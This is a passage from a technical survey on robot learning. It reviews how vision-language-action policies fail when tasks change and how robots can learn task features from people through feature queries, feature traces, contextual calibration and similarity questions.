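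An average over many changes can hide the important ones. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, separated changes after which the old movement still works from changes that require a different movement. They tested π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the success rates in per cent were:

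| Model | No change | Reworded instruction | New appearance | Objects swapped | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |

The altered tasks come from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which concluded that scores above 90 per cent largely reflect memorisation. When a test changed the instruction, the released LIBERO-PRO code gave the policy the old wording but scored it on the new task. Chen and colleagues corrected this fault before measuring. They also checked that the altered tasks were possible. On one group with new goals, a script given the position of every object succeeded 90 times out of 100, while π0.5 succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

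To see what π0.5 did when it failed, researchers labelled recordings of 381 attempts at altered tasks. In 69 per cent, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27 per cent and moved incoherently in 4 per cent. In nine trials, the researchers swapped the requested object with another and then shifted the replacement by 10 centimetres. The robot went for the replacement every time and adjusted to its shifted position, which shows that it was using its cameras but tracking the wrong object.

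These benchmarks show whether a policy represents the right object and goal, but much less about whether it represents preferences for how the robot moves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, success depended only on the final state, so a robot that put coffee down in the right place after carrying it over a laptop would have passed.

Shortcuts can also come from the way researchers assemble their data. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how much an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about the task. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and with the two varying independently inside each dataset, the normalised measure is

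I = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and I falls to one third.

They then trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm with one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded 20 per cent of the time and often performed the task it had learned from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75 per cent and removed the shortcut. Variety alone was not enough in simulation, where a smaller model's success in new combinations fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had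 its own viewpoint.

Chen and colleagues ran a test much like the laptop example on a real robot arm. They trained it on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training in one layout and in 30 of 40 after training in four. Training on matched pairs of layouts raised this to 35.

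The differences between layouts also have to be visible to the robot. In one simulated version, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the unaltered tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

A new user can cause failures even when the scene hasn't changed. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports that performance on the same physical task varies substantially with how people phrase it. The researchers compare each phrasing with a command that names every action, object and destination. If the robot succeeds only with the full command, it can do the task but failed because of the user's wording.

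### Telling a wrong choice from poor sight or clumsy movement

A robot that fails after somebody moves an object may have the wrong representation of the task, but it may also have failed to recognise the object in its new place or been unable to perform the new movement. The drops that Fei and colleagues found could come from perception when the camera was moved, and from motor control when the starting position changed. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes its model's 21.3-point drop under layout changes to a limited ability to adapt trajectories to unfamiliar placements.

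A success rate doesn't show where an attempt failed, so researchers record the stages of each attempt separately. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a robot moved its gripper close to the correct object, grasped it and finished the task. Over 50 simulated tasks, a version of π0 got close in 84.5 per cent of attempts, grasped the object in 54.4 per cent and finished in 30.4 per cent. Most of the failures therefore came after the robot had approached the right object. But approaching the right object is a weak test when the scene contains few alternatives. When the scenes included distracting objects and the instructions required common sense, the approach rate fell to 38.9 per cent.

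*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) adds a control for guessing. GR00T N1.7 had to choose between two bowls using a word for a nearby landmark, which the researchers replaced with synonyms and made-up words. The arm went to the right bowl with the synonyms but rarely with the made-up words, so the policy was responding to meaning. It still failed to complete the task with some synonyms.

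Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, looked for the cause inside the network. They made the requested object and another object swap places, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The researchers then left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three models still went where the original task would have taken them. π0, π0.5 and a third related model mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

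Next they measured how strongly the network's attention linked the object's name to each part of the image. When a wine bottle moved, the share of this attention on the bottle rose from 0 to 30 per cent in π0.5. In π0 the attention did not follow the bottle. Both models made the same mistake, but only π0.5 had located the object.

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the arm directly or through the image regions that match the object's name. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time and used a stricter count of successes. The unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, compared with 64 when the direct route was blocked and none when the image route was blocked. Blocking the direct route hardly mattered in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. So π0.5 could locate the object and used that information, but the direct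 route often sent the arm to the old place.

Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route raised success on a group of tasks with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. This required no retraining, so the robot must already have had the motor skill for the additional successes. The same adjustment did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the network barely linked the name to the object.

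How far an object has moved also matters. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects by less than 20 centimetres and left their old places empty, π0 still reached 42.5 per cent of them, but it reached none that had moved farther. Its successes probably came from small visual corrections near the end of a familiar movement.

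## Asking people which features matter, and when

A robot that can already compute its distance to the laptop and to the table's edge can ask its owner which of the two matters. Teaching a robot a feature it cannot yet compute is harder and requires other methods. Asking works only if people can answer questions about features and the robot asks them in a form people understand.

### Label, demonstration and feature queries

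Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of question a robot can ask its teacher. With a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was correct. With a *demonstration query*, it sets up a situation, for example by moving its hand to an unusual starting point, and asks the person to show it what to do from there. With a *feature query*, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the tilt of the mug matters.

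If the robot carries a tilted mug over the laptop and the owner says this was wrong, the robot doesn't know whether the tilt or the laptop was the problem. Another demonstration may leave the same doubt. If the robot asks whether tilt matters, the answer applies to every movement it might make. Cakmak and Thomaz took the idea of asking about features from text classification, where people can say that a word is a strong sign of a category much more quickly than they can label documents one by one.

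In their first experiment, twelve people took the robot's place. They watched two recorded demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain order (a stand-in for making a sandwich). They could ask the experimenter anything except what the task was for, and then had to do the task themselves with the objects rearranged. Each person asked 41 questions on average, in about 25 minutes. Of these questions, 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent label queries and 4 per cent demonstration queries.

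The 82 per cent includes any question that asked in general terms about some aspect of the task. Only 28 per cent of these feature queries asked whether a feature mattered, so direct questions about relevance made up only about 23 per cent of everything people asked. Another 35 per cent of feature queries asked whether a feature had to have a certain value, 27 per cent whether it could, and 10 per cent which values were allowed. Participants accompanied 59 per cent of feature queries with a gesture or action that showed what they meant. One participant, for example, gripped a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered.

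In the second experiment, 18 people guided the arm of Simon, an upper-body humanoid robot, through three skills. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions. The questions were label queries for pouring cereal, demonstration queries for salting a salad and feature queries for pouring a soft drink. The last two columns of the table show numbers of participants.

| Query | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest to answer |
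|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

The rankings for smartness differed significantly, but those for ease did not. A few participants did not understand the feature queries until the experimenter repeated them. Excluding these cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

The experiment always paired each kind of question with the same skill, so the rankings may partly reflect the skill or the particular questions. Cakmak and Thomaz did not train a robot on the answers, so the experiment measured how people received the questions, not how much a robot would have learned from the answers. They recommended that robots mainly ask feature queries, but warned that these are the hardest to generate in a form people can interpret.

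### Picking features from a list

A robot with many candidate features can also list them and ask the person about all of them at once. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2016), in *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, tried this with crowd workers. The list had 16 features computed from images, such as colour, height and volume. Workers ticked the ones they thought would help a robot tell bowls, cups, pitchers and plates apart, or sort four kinds of groceries. On the dishes, a classifier that used the ticked features did worse on average than one that used all 16. On the groceries, it did about as well as automatic selection. When asked what else would help, workers named features such as shape, material and the presence of a handle. None of these was on the list as such, so the discouraging results may be due to the list as much as to the workers' choices.

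Two years later, the same researchers got a better result with 84 features and real groceries. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) described the study in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*. Thirty people helped a robot distinguish produce, snacks, tins and jars, and drinks. Ten ticked useful features and ten crossed out useless ones. The other ten picked three example objects from each class, and a program inferred the features from those examples. Afterwards, half of these ten also ticked features and the other half also crossed them out, so there were five ways of asking.

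The researchers then trained classifiers on 12 or 100 labelled images and tested them on 1,000 others. With 12 images, automatic selection was not significantly more accurate than using all 84 features. The features people ticked gave significantly higher accuracy than either, and they also beat crossing out and picking examples. With 100 images, ticking, picking examples and automatic selection were about equally accurate, and all three beat using every feature. Neither combined method was the best in either case. Bullard and colleagues had expected people to do better with examples than with a list, because they thought a robot's features might not be intuitive.

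The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the researchers trained on ten random sets of images for each of the ten people who ticked features and counted the outcomes as 100 observations.

The longer list may also have been easier to prune. The researchers classed 51 of its 84 features as describing the robot's body or the noise in the room, neither of which helps to tell a banana from a tin. All 16 features in the earlier study described the object. People may therefore have helped mostly by removing obviously irrelevant features, and crossing out features also beat automatic selection with 12 images. Such pruning would still be useful for a robot that tracks dozens of quantities and has seen only a few demonstrations.

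In a follow-up survey, 48 people chose features for playing Pac-Man, for steering a robot through a crowd, and for telling fire from smoke in thermal images. Bullard and colleagues compared these choices with feature sets validated in earlier work. The choices matched the validated sets closely for Pac-Man and crowd navigation but not for the thermal images, where the validated features included the skewness of pixel intensities. People seem able to select features when they understand what the features mean.

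### Choosing what to ask next

A robot that can ask several kinds of question has to decide which to ask first. Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova tested this in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, using a robot that was learning to recognise main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks from 90 features. At each turn, the robot could request an example of a class or ask for the label of an object in view. It could also ask which features were useful, but only once, since the answer would not change.

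Some strategies always asked about features first, then asked for examples or labels. On a task where the objects always looked the same, the accuracy of these strategies levelled off after about 20 questions. Strategies that asked only for examples or only for labels levelled off after about 40 questions, at a lower accuracy.

A strategy that chose questions at random showed how much the feature query contributed. Its accuracy jumped once it asked about features, and until then it did no better than the strategies that never asked. One task had 55 objects, so the feature query was one of 60 possible questions. The other had 12 objects and 17 possible questions. If every question was equally likely, the strategy had about a 29 per cent chance of asking about features within 20 turns in the first task and about a 70 per cent chance in the second. This explains why it caught up only in the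 second task.

The most elaborate strategy also decided whether to ask anything at all. It scored the current state of learning as

U = w₁ · D + w₂ · B.

D measures how confidently the classifiers separate the most likely and least likely examples of each class. B is the number of examples in the rarest class divided by the number in the most common class. For each possible question, the robot simulated the answers and weighted the resulting scores by each answer's probability. It asked the best question only if it expected U to rise. It could not simulate every subset of 90 features, so it used the subsets that automatic selection would have picked in place of the person's answer.

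This helped when objects changed slowly, as when pasta moves from a box to a pot to a bowl. In a scene that changed every 20 turns, the robot spread 60 questions over 374 turns and did significantly better than with any other strategy. With the others, it asked a question every turn and used up all 60 after seeing about three versions of the scene. However, 52 per cent of its questions were requests for examples, compared with about 13 per cent for a fixed-order strategy, and these requests took the teacher more time and effort. One of the researchers acted as the teacher throughout, so the benefit of asking for features early assumes a teacher who knows which ones to choose.

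### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Robots often learn preferences by showing a person two trajectories and asking which is better. The answer is easy to give but contains little information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked which feature was most responsible for the choice.

They modelled the choice between trajectories with the noisily rational model, and the reason in a similar way. Signs aside, the probability that a person names feature f is

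P(f) ∝ exp(β · |θ_f| · |ΔΦ_f|),

where θ_f is the feature's weight, ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in that feature's total, and β reflects how reliably the person answers. People therefore tend to name a feature that matters to them and also differs between the two options.

The two routes past the laptop differ by 4 in both nearness and curvature. An owner who prefers the detour may dislike nearness (a weight of −1) or like curves (a weight of +1). With β = 1 and only these two features, an owner who dislikes nearness names the laptop with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98 per cent, while an owner who likes curves names it about 2 per cent of the time. If the two explanations start at even odds, the answer "the laptop" shifts the odds to about 55 to 1 in favour of disliking nearness. If the routes differed by only 0.5 in each feature, the same answer would shift them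 to just 1.6 to 1.

The choice of trajectories matters a lot, so Basu and colleagues had the robot select the pair for which it expected the person's answer to rule out the most probability among the possible weights. They tested this on driving, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. In simulation, asking for reasons produced more accurate rewards with the same number of queries, even when the simulated people made mistakes.

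In a pilot study, people also seemed to choose between trajectories more reliably when they were asked the extra question. Their estimated reliability rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means choosing the better one 94 per cent of the time instead of 69. Basu and colleagues suspect that their method selected easier pairs, since it favours trajectories that differ in only a few features.

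Ten students then answered 20 queries of each type and compared the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time. But 20 queries with reasons involve up to 40 answers, so the comparison does not show which method makes better use of a person's time. The participants were also comfortable with feature queries, and other people may not be.

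Participants could decline to give a reason. In simulations with one set of true weights, the robot assigned a probability of 0.6 to weights close to the true ones without this option, and at least 0.8 with it. But when the robot also predicted when people would decline and chose its questions accordingly, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected a better model of the user to help, and they attribute the failure to how the model interacted with their rule for selecting questions.

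### Features that matter only in some situations

When Simon asked whether it could pour from different heights, one of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants thought neither yes nor no was the right answer, because "it depended". Similarly, at the desk, distance to the laptop matters when the mug is full but hardly at all when it is empty. If the robot keeps the feature on its list, it takes unnecessary detours with empty mugs, and if it drops the feature, it carries full mugs over the keyboard.

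In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that the owner's underlying preference stays the same in such cases and only the importance of the feature changes. They have the robot learn a *calibrated feature*, φ′(s), which takes the ordinary feature value and the full state and returns an adjusted value. With a full mug, the calibrated distance is low near the laptop and high far away. With an empty mug, it is about the same everywhere. Nobody tells the robot that the mug's fullness makes the difference, so it has to learn this too.

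The person teaches a calibrated feature by answering *contextual feature queries*. The robot shows two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature, given the situation. The person can choose the first, the second or "equal", and should ignore all other features. For example, if the feature is distance from the laptop, a state in which the robot holds a mug at the far end of the desk respects it even if the mug is upside down.

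The robot treats these answers as noisy comparisons under the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the noisily rational model for two options:

P(s₁ over s₂) = exp(φ′(s₁)) / (exp(φ′(s₁)) + exp(φ′(s₂))).

A small neural network computes φ′, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P),

where y is 1 if the person chose the first state, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they answered "equal".

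If the network gives two states the values 2 and 0.5, P is about 0.82. If the person chose the first state, the loss is 0.20, and training lowers it further by pushing the values apart. If the person answered "equal", the loss is 0.95, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the two values are the same. The network learns from "equal" answers that distance makes no difference when the mug is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave these answers ten times the weight of other answers.

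The robot then learns a reward that is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, R(s) = θ · φ′(s). It shows the person pairs of states again, but now asks which one they prefer overall, and fits the weights θ to the answers. The calibrated features stay fixed at this stage, so a second owner who cares more about the laptop and less about the stove can reuse them with new weights.

The researchers simulated an arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. For comparison, they trained networks on preferences from one or more other tasks, without separating the effect of context. Each approach had 100 questions for learning the representation when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected all three. The table gives the percentage of new pairs of states that each approach ranked correctly after five further preference queries. Where context affected one feature, the table gives the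 range across the three possible features.

| Task | One feature: calibrated | One feature: best alternative | All three: calibrated | All three: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 79–80 | 65–67 | 81 | 74 |
| Cup | 75–81 | 65–69 | 81 | 71 |
| Utensil | 80–86 | 69–74 | 79 | 75 |

The calibrated method's largest advantage with five or ten preference queries was 14.9 percentage points. In the tests where context affected only one feature, however, the method was given the identity of that feature in advance and used all 100 questions on it. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

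Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the preference queries. That figure excludes the questions used to learn the representation. If five preference queries replace fifty, the total for a first task falls from 150 to 105. The saving becomes large only when the robot reuses the features for other tasks or other people.

Twelve people then taught the robot two features: how far a utensil should stay from a person depending on its sharpness, and how far the robot's hand should stay from a stove depending on its heat. They answered 100 queries for each feature, then rated four unlabelled versions on a scale from 4 to 28. The uncalibrated feature averaged 12.3. Versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so the second 50 answers added little. Participants judged coloured maps of the feature's values, not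 a moving robot. The researchers had told them which part of the situation to consider, so the study doesn't show whether people would think of it unprompted.

People's preferences varied widely. For the utensil, six of the twelve just wanted sharper objects kept farther away. The other six described five different rules, such as a personal safety zone that no utensil should enter, or a minimum distance for forks and knives but none for spoons. For the stove, seven shared a general preference and five had their own rules. A robot could start from the common preference, but it would have to ask more questions to suit about half of these people.

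In simulation, the method had trouble with situations that vary continuously. It failed to learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The researchers attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important regions. The simulated person's rules changed abruptly at exactly zero heat or zero fullness, but both values were random numbers between 0 and 1, so a stove that was exactly off would almost never have appeared in a question. The user study had eight fixed heat levels, including off, and the same failure did not appear.

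In a related failure, the calibrated laptop distance was low almost everywhere when the cup was full. Under the simulated person's rule, the true value was zero over the nearest 87 per cent of the range of distances and rose only beyond that, so most random pairs would have looked equal. Choosing pairs more deliberately might fix both problems, as might collecting many answers within one important situation.

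### Wording, candidates and the limits of yes or no

Robots can avoid technical language by showing what they mean. The robot Simon asked about the orientation of its hand around one axis by moving the hand as it spoke, so it didn't have to name the axis. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, four fifths of the questions were yes-or-no questions, sometimes ending in "right?" when the person asking expected a yes. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots could phrase questions this way to show what they expect, though people may also say yes to a leading question out of politeness, without thinking about it.

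Naming a feature can also help people answer other questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare trajectories, with or without a sentence naming the feature that the robot was unsure about. With the sentence, the robot learned the reward more accurately, and participants found the queries easier and less work. But some felt constrained, and one did not know how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The simulations support this complaint. When one feature was uncertain, naming it helped over the first few queries, but accuracy later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the question as the robot becomes more certain.

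The number of candidates limits how the robot can ask. With Simon, one feature query and its answer took about 17 seconds. At that pace, asking about eight candidates would take just over two minutes, but asking about 84 would take 23 minutes. Bullard and colleagues arranged their 84 features in a hierarchy so that people could tick whole groups. A language model can also shorten the list beforehand, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where one filtered eight candidates for carrying coffee. Either way, the person needs a way to say that a feature is missing, as the crowd workers did when they mentioned handles.

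A plain yes can also leave out a condition. Fifteen of Simon's 18 teachers answered its feature queries with just yes or no. Some participants wrote afterwards that they hadn't trusted the robot to understand more, and one had said yes to a way of pouring cereal that would only work with a full box. A robot could offer "it depends" as a third answer and ask contextual queries only about the features that get that answer. Those queries took five or six seconds each in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, so asking 50 about one feature takes about five minutes. The two states in a contextual query also have to differ in the right respects. One participant wanted the robot's hand to stay farther from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula, and questions that varied only the heat would not have revealed the exception.

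## Teaching the robot a feature it cannot yet compute

Suppose the robot has no feature for nearness to the laptop. Its owner can say that the laptop matters, but the robot has no feature to assign a weight to. It first has to learn to compute nearness from the raw state.

In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious approach, asking the owner for numbers, fails. The robot would move its gripper to many positions, ask how near each one is on a scale from 0 to 1, and fit a network to the answers. The network would need a very large set of labels, since ten positions along each of three axes already make 1,000. People are also unreliable when they put precise numbers on their preferences. An owner who rates a position 0.6 might rate it 0.8 a few minutes later, but would have little trouble saying which of two positions is nearer.

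### Feature traces

Bobu and colleagues' method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), collects many such comparisons at once through *feature traces*. To teach nearness to the laptop, the owner places the gripper directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way. The owner then repeats this in other directions and from other heights, because repeating the same trace would teach the robot nothing new.

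FERL assumes that the feature never increases along a trace, so in any pair of states, the earlier one has a value at least as high as the later one. A trace of 20 states therefore gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons, and ten such traces give 1,900, without the owner stating any numbers. The 190 comparisons from one trace carry less information than 190 separate answers would, because the 19 between neighbouring states imply the other 171.

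The robot represents the feature as a small neural network and trains it on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, much as it does with contextual feature queries. Here the order of the states replaces the person's choice, so the loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the model's probability that the earlier state has the higher value. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 3 and the later one a value of 1, the loss is 0.13. Reversing the two values would raise it to 2.13. Because the model is probabilistic, an unsteady hand that briefly moves the gripper back towards the laptop does little harm.

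Comparing states only within each trace doesn't put different traces on the same scale. The network could order every pair within a trace correctly while its values fall from 5 to 4 on the left of the laptop and from 2 to 1 on the right. A robot with this feature would wrongly treat the right side as farther from the laptop. FERL therefore also assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. It pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other, does the same with the ends, and treats the two states in each pair as having equal feature values. Ten traces give 90 of these pairs, which work in training like "equal" answers to contextual feature queries. The full loss adds the losses from both kinds of pair, with the equal pairs weighted by a factor λ.

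The assumption about end states also lets the owner set the size and shape of the region to avoid. One feature in the experiments was a person's comfort zone, which extends farther in front than to the sides. The researchers taught it with long traces in front of the person and short ones at the sides. The network had to give all the end points the same value, so it learned an elongated zone.

Some features don't fit these assumptions. For example, a feature might take high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values between them, so a trace that starts between the objects does not start at the maximum. In such cases the person can give the feature's value at the start or end of the trace as a percentage of its range. This requires numerical labels again, but at most two per trace.

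### Adding the feature to the reward

In the original version of FERL, the need for a new feature comes up while the robot is working. The robot carries the mug over the laptop, and the owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot judges that none of its features can explain the push, it asks for traces and trains a new feature. It then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push.

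The robot treats the push as if it had bent the whole planned trajectory τ smoothly into a new one, τ_H. It changes the weights in the direction of the difference:

θ ← θ + α (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)).

This is Ziebart's update, except that the corrected trajectory replaces the demonstrations and the robot's own plan replaces the prediction. If the push lowers the total for nearness from 4 to 1 and α is 0.5, the weight goes from 0 to −1.5. The robot changes only the new feature's weight, because earlier research found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. It then plans a new path.

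The 2022 paper adds a version for a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches each feature with its own set of traces, then gives a few demonstrations of the task. The robot learns the feature weights from these demonstrations by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### How well people can teach features

Bobu and colleagues tested feature traces on a real arm with seven joints. Someone familiar with the algorithm taught six features: height above the table, uprightness of the cup, nearness to a laptop, nearness to a laptop in a place it had not been during teaching, the comfort zone and the two-object feature. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace.

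Four traces were enough for good results with table height and the laptop in its usual place. More traces generally reduced the error and made it depend less on which traces the robot received. The two-object feature was the hardest. The network learned its general shape but not its details, which it did learn when the researchers gave it fewer input numbers. In all these tests, the robot received the objects' positions directly, and each network received only positions or only orientations.

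An online study during the pandemic tested the method with people who did not know the algorithm. Twelve participants, all with a technical background, dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature and seeing what the robot had learned from it, they gave ten traces each for table height, the laptop and the comfort zone. The resulting features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with only twelve people this doesn't show that the two were equally good.

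Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to produce with a mouse. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. A teacher's confidence may therefore help the robot decide whether to keep a feature. However, the researchers had told everyone which features to teach, whereas an owner who has just pushed the arm away from a laptop would have to work out which feature to teach alone.

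### Feature traces compared with deep IRL

To test whether the learned features led to better rewards, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL, in which a network learns the reward directly from demonstrations. In the tests with one missing feature, the robot already knew two others, one of which was irrelevant. FERL received up to ten traces and a push, while deep IRL received up to ten demonstrations and the same two known features. The demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, so deep IRL had more data.

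In the tests that started from scratch, the true reward depended on one, two or three features. With three features, FERL received up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,100 recorded states), while deep IRL received up to 30 demonstrations (about 1,900 states).

| Features to learn | Taught by | FERL's reward compared with deep IRL's |
|---|---|---|
| One missing, two already known | Expert, real arm | More accurate with any amount of data |
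| One missing, two already known | Novices, simulated arm | More accurate |
| One to three, none known | Expert, real arm | More accurate overall, but paths equally good when only table height mattered |
| One to three, none known | Novices, simulated arm | No reliable difference |

With one feature missing, deep IRL did not improve steadily as demonstrations increased to ten, and its results varied a lot depending on which demonstrations it received. The researchers accept that it might catch up with many more demonstrations. The test design also favored FERL somewhat, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the person taught.

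The last row shows the main weakness in the evidence. Novices' features were good enough when the robot's other features were exact, but not when the reward was built entirely from novices' features. The simulator put the novices at a disadvantage, as mentioned earlier, but FERL also had help from an expert, who supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set its weights. No test in the paper has novices do all of the teaching, either for FERL or for the method it is compared with.

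### Teaching relations between objects

Traces suit features that change gradually. Bobu and colleagues expected people to find traces cumbersome for features that change abruptly. Contact is one such feature. Suppose a cup is lifted off the table during a trace, touching the table in ten states and not in the other ten. Of the 190 pairs of states, 90 have the same true value, but the loss still pushes their learned values apart.

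The robot also needs to recognise a relation such as "near" or "upright" with its own sensors. A depth camera produces a *point cloud*, a set of points in space on the surfaces it can see. Earlier methods that learned relations directly from point clouds needed thousands of labelled examples, far more than an owner would provide. In their 2021 work on perceptual concepts, Bobu and colleagues reduced the number by using a simulator, which knows the exact position, orientation and size of every object. Their method has four steps:

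1. The robot asks whether the relation concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative positions matter, and whether size matters. It drops the inputs that the answers rule out.
2. The person labels simulated scenes with yes or no, for example whether the mug is near the can. A small network learns the relation from the objects' geometry.
3. This network labels 80,000 random simulated scenes automatically.
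4. A larger network learns the relation from the point clouds of those scenes. It is the only one the robot needs when it works with real objects.

The labels are yes or no, but the networks return values between 0 and 1, so the robot can search for the position where a relation holds most strongly.

The choice of scenes matters because most relations are rare. For seven of the nine relations in the experiments, only about 7 in 100 random scenes were positive examples. A person can arrange the objects to create more positive examples, but an expert needed ten minutes for 100 arranged scenes and only two minutes to label 100 ready-made ones. The robot can also choose better scenes itself, and the best strategy combined random scenes, scenes for which the network's output was close to 0.5, and slightly altered copies of examples from the rarer class.

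The nine relations included near, above, upright, in front of and on top of. With 500 labels, or about ten minutes of an expert's time, the final network classified at least 80 per cent of new scenes correctly in most cases, where guessing would give 50. A network trained directly on point clouds with the same number of human labels eventually reached 70 per cent for "near" and two versions of "above". It did no better than guessing on the other six, which depend on an object's shape, such as the position of a bowl's opening or a kettle's lid. When the robot used the learned relations to choose a new position for an object, the intended relation actually held more than half the time. For several relations, the directly trained network succeeded in barely 10 per cent of cases.

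These numbers come from simulated answers. Accuracy held up when the researchers reversed 1 to 10 per cent of the labels at random and fell sharply at 25 per cent. However, they note that real people's mistakes may not be random. An owner who consistently counts tilted mugs as upright would teach that error to the first network, which would then copy it into the 80,000 automatic labels. On a real arm, the method found good positions for unfamiliar objects, but the robot sometimes knocked the moved object into the other one because the planner did not check for collisions.

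None of the nine relations measures contact. "On top of" compares the direction from one object to the other with the lower object's vertical axis, so a cup hovering above a kettle satisfies it. The researchers name support as a possible extension. Contact seems like a good candidate for the same method, since a simulator can calculate it and people can easily say whether two objects touch, but a depth camera may not see the point of contact.

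### Similarity questions

All these methods need a person who can pick out one feature at a time. Bobu and colleagues argued in the 2023 SIRL study that people can't always break what they care about into parts they could teach separately. Their robot instead shows three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. If the person pairs two that look different but both stay low and far from the laptop, the answer gives the robot information about height and distance, even though the person named neither.

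The robot learns an embedding in which similar trajectories lie close together. Let d be the squared distance between two embeddings. If a person judges A and B alike and C the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + m, 0),

where m is a margin. Suppose A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (1, 1), with a margin of 1. The first term is zero because A is already closer to B than to C by the full margin. The second term is 1 because B is equally far from both. Training therefore moves B towards A and away from C.

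In the simulations described earlier, the robot arm, which was the more complex environment, needed more answers than the simpler world of 5 by 5 cells. With 100 answers about the arm, a reward learned on top of the embedding predicted new preferences no better than chance, and with 500 it began to do better than the alternatives. In the simpler world, 100 answers were enough.

This is a lot to ask of one owner, but the answers can come from other people. In the study with ten users, the researchers trained an embedding on the answers of nine and used it to learn the preferences of the tenth. It worked about as well as an embedding that included the tenth person's answers. But it was easy for the users to agree because all ten knew in advance which two features mattered.

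Similarity questions become hard when several features change at once, and some users reported this difficulty. If one trajectory matches A in height and another matches it in distance, the person has to decide which match counts for more. The answer may then reflect how much the person cares about each feature, which the method was supposed to leave for the next stage.

### Rankings that adjust what a camera-based robot sees

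SIRL took lists of positions and angles as input. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to robots that work from camera images. These robots commonly use a visual encoder, a network that is trained on large image collections and turns each image into a vector. The vector may describe the background and the robot's own arm as thoroughly as the things the owner cares about.

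Training a reward network on preferences between videos takes many answers, and Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day. They used people's answers only to adjust the encoder. The person ranks three videos, and the method assumes that the best video is more similar to the second-best than to the worst. It then adjusts the encoder until the distances between the videos match that assumption.

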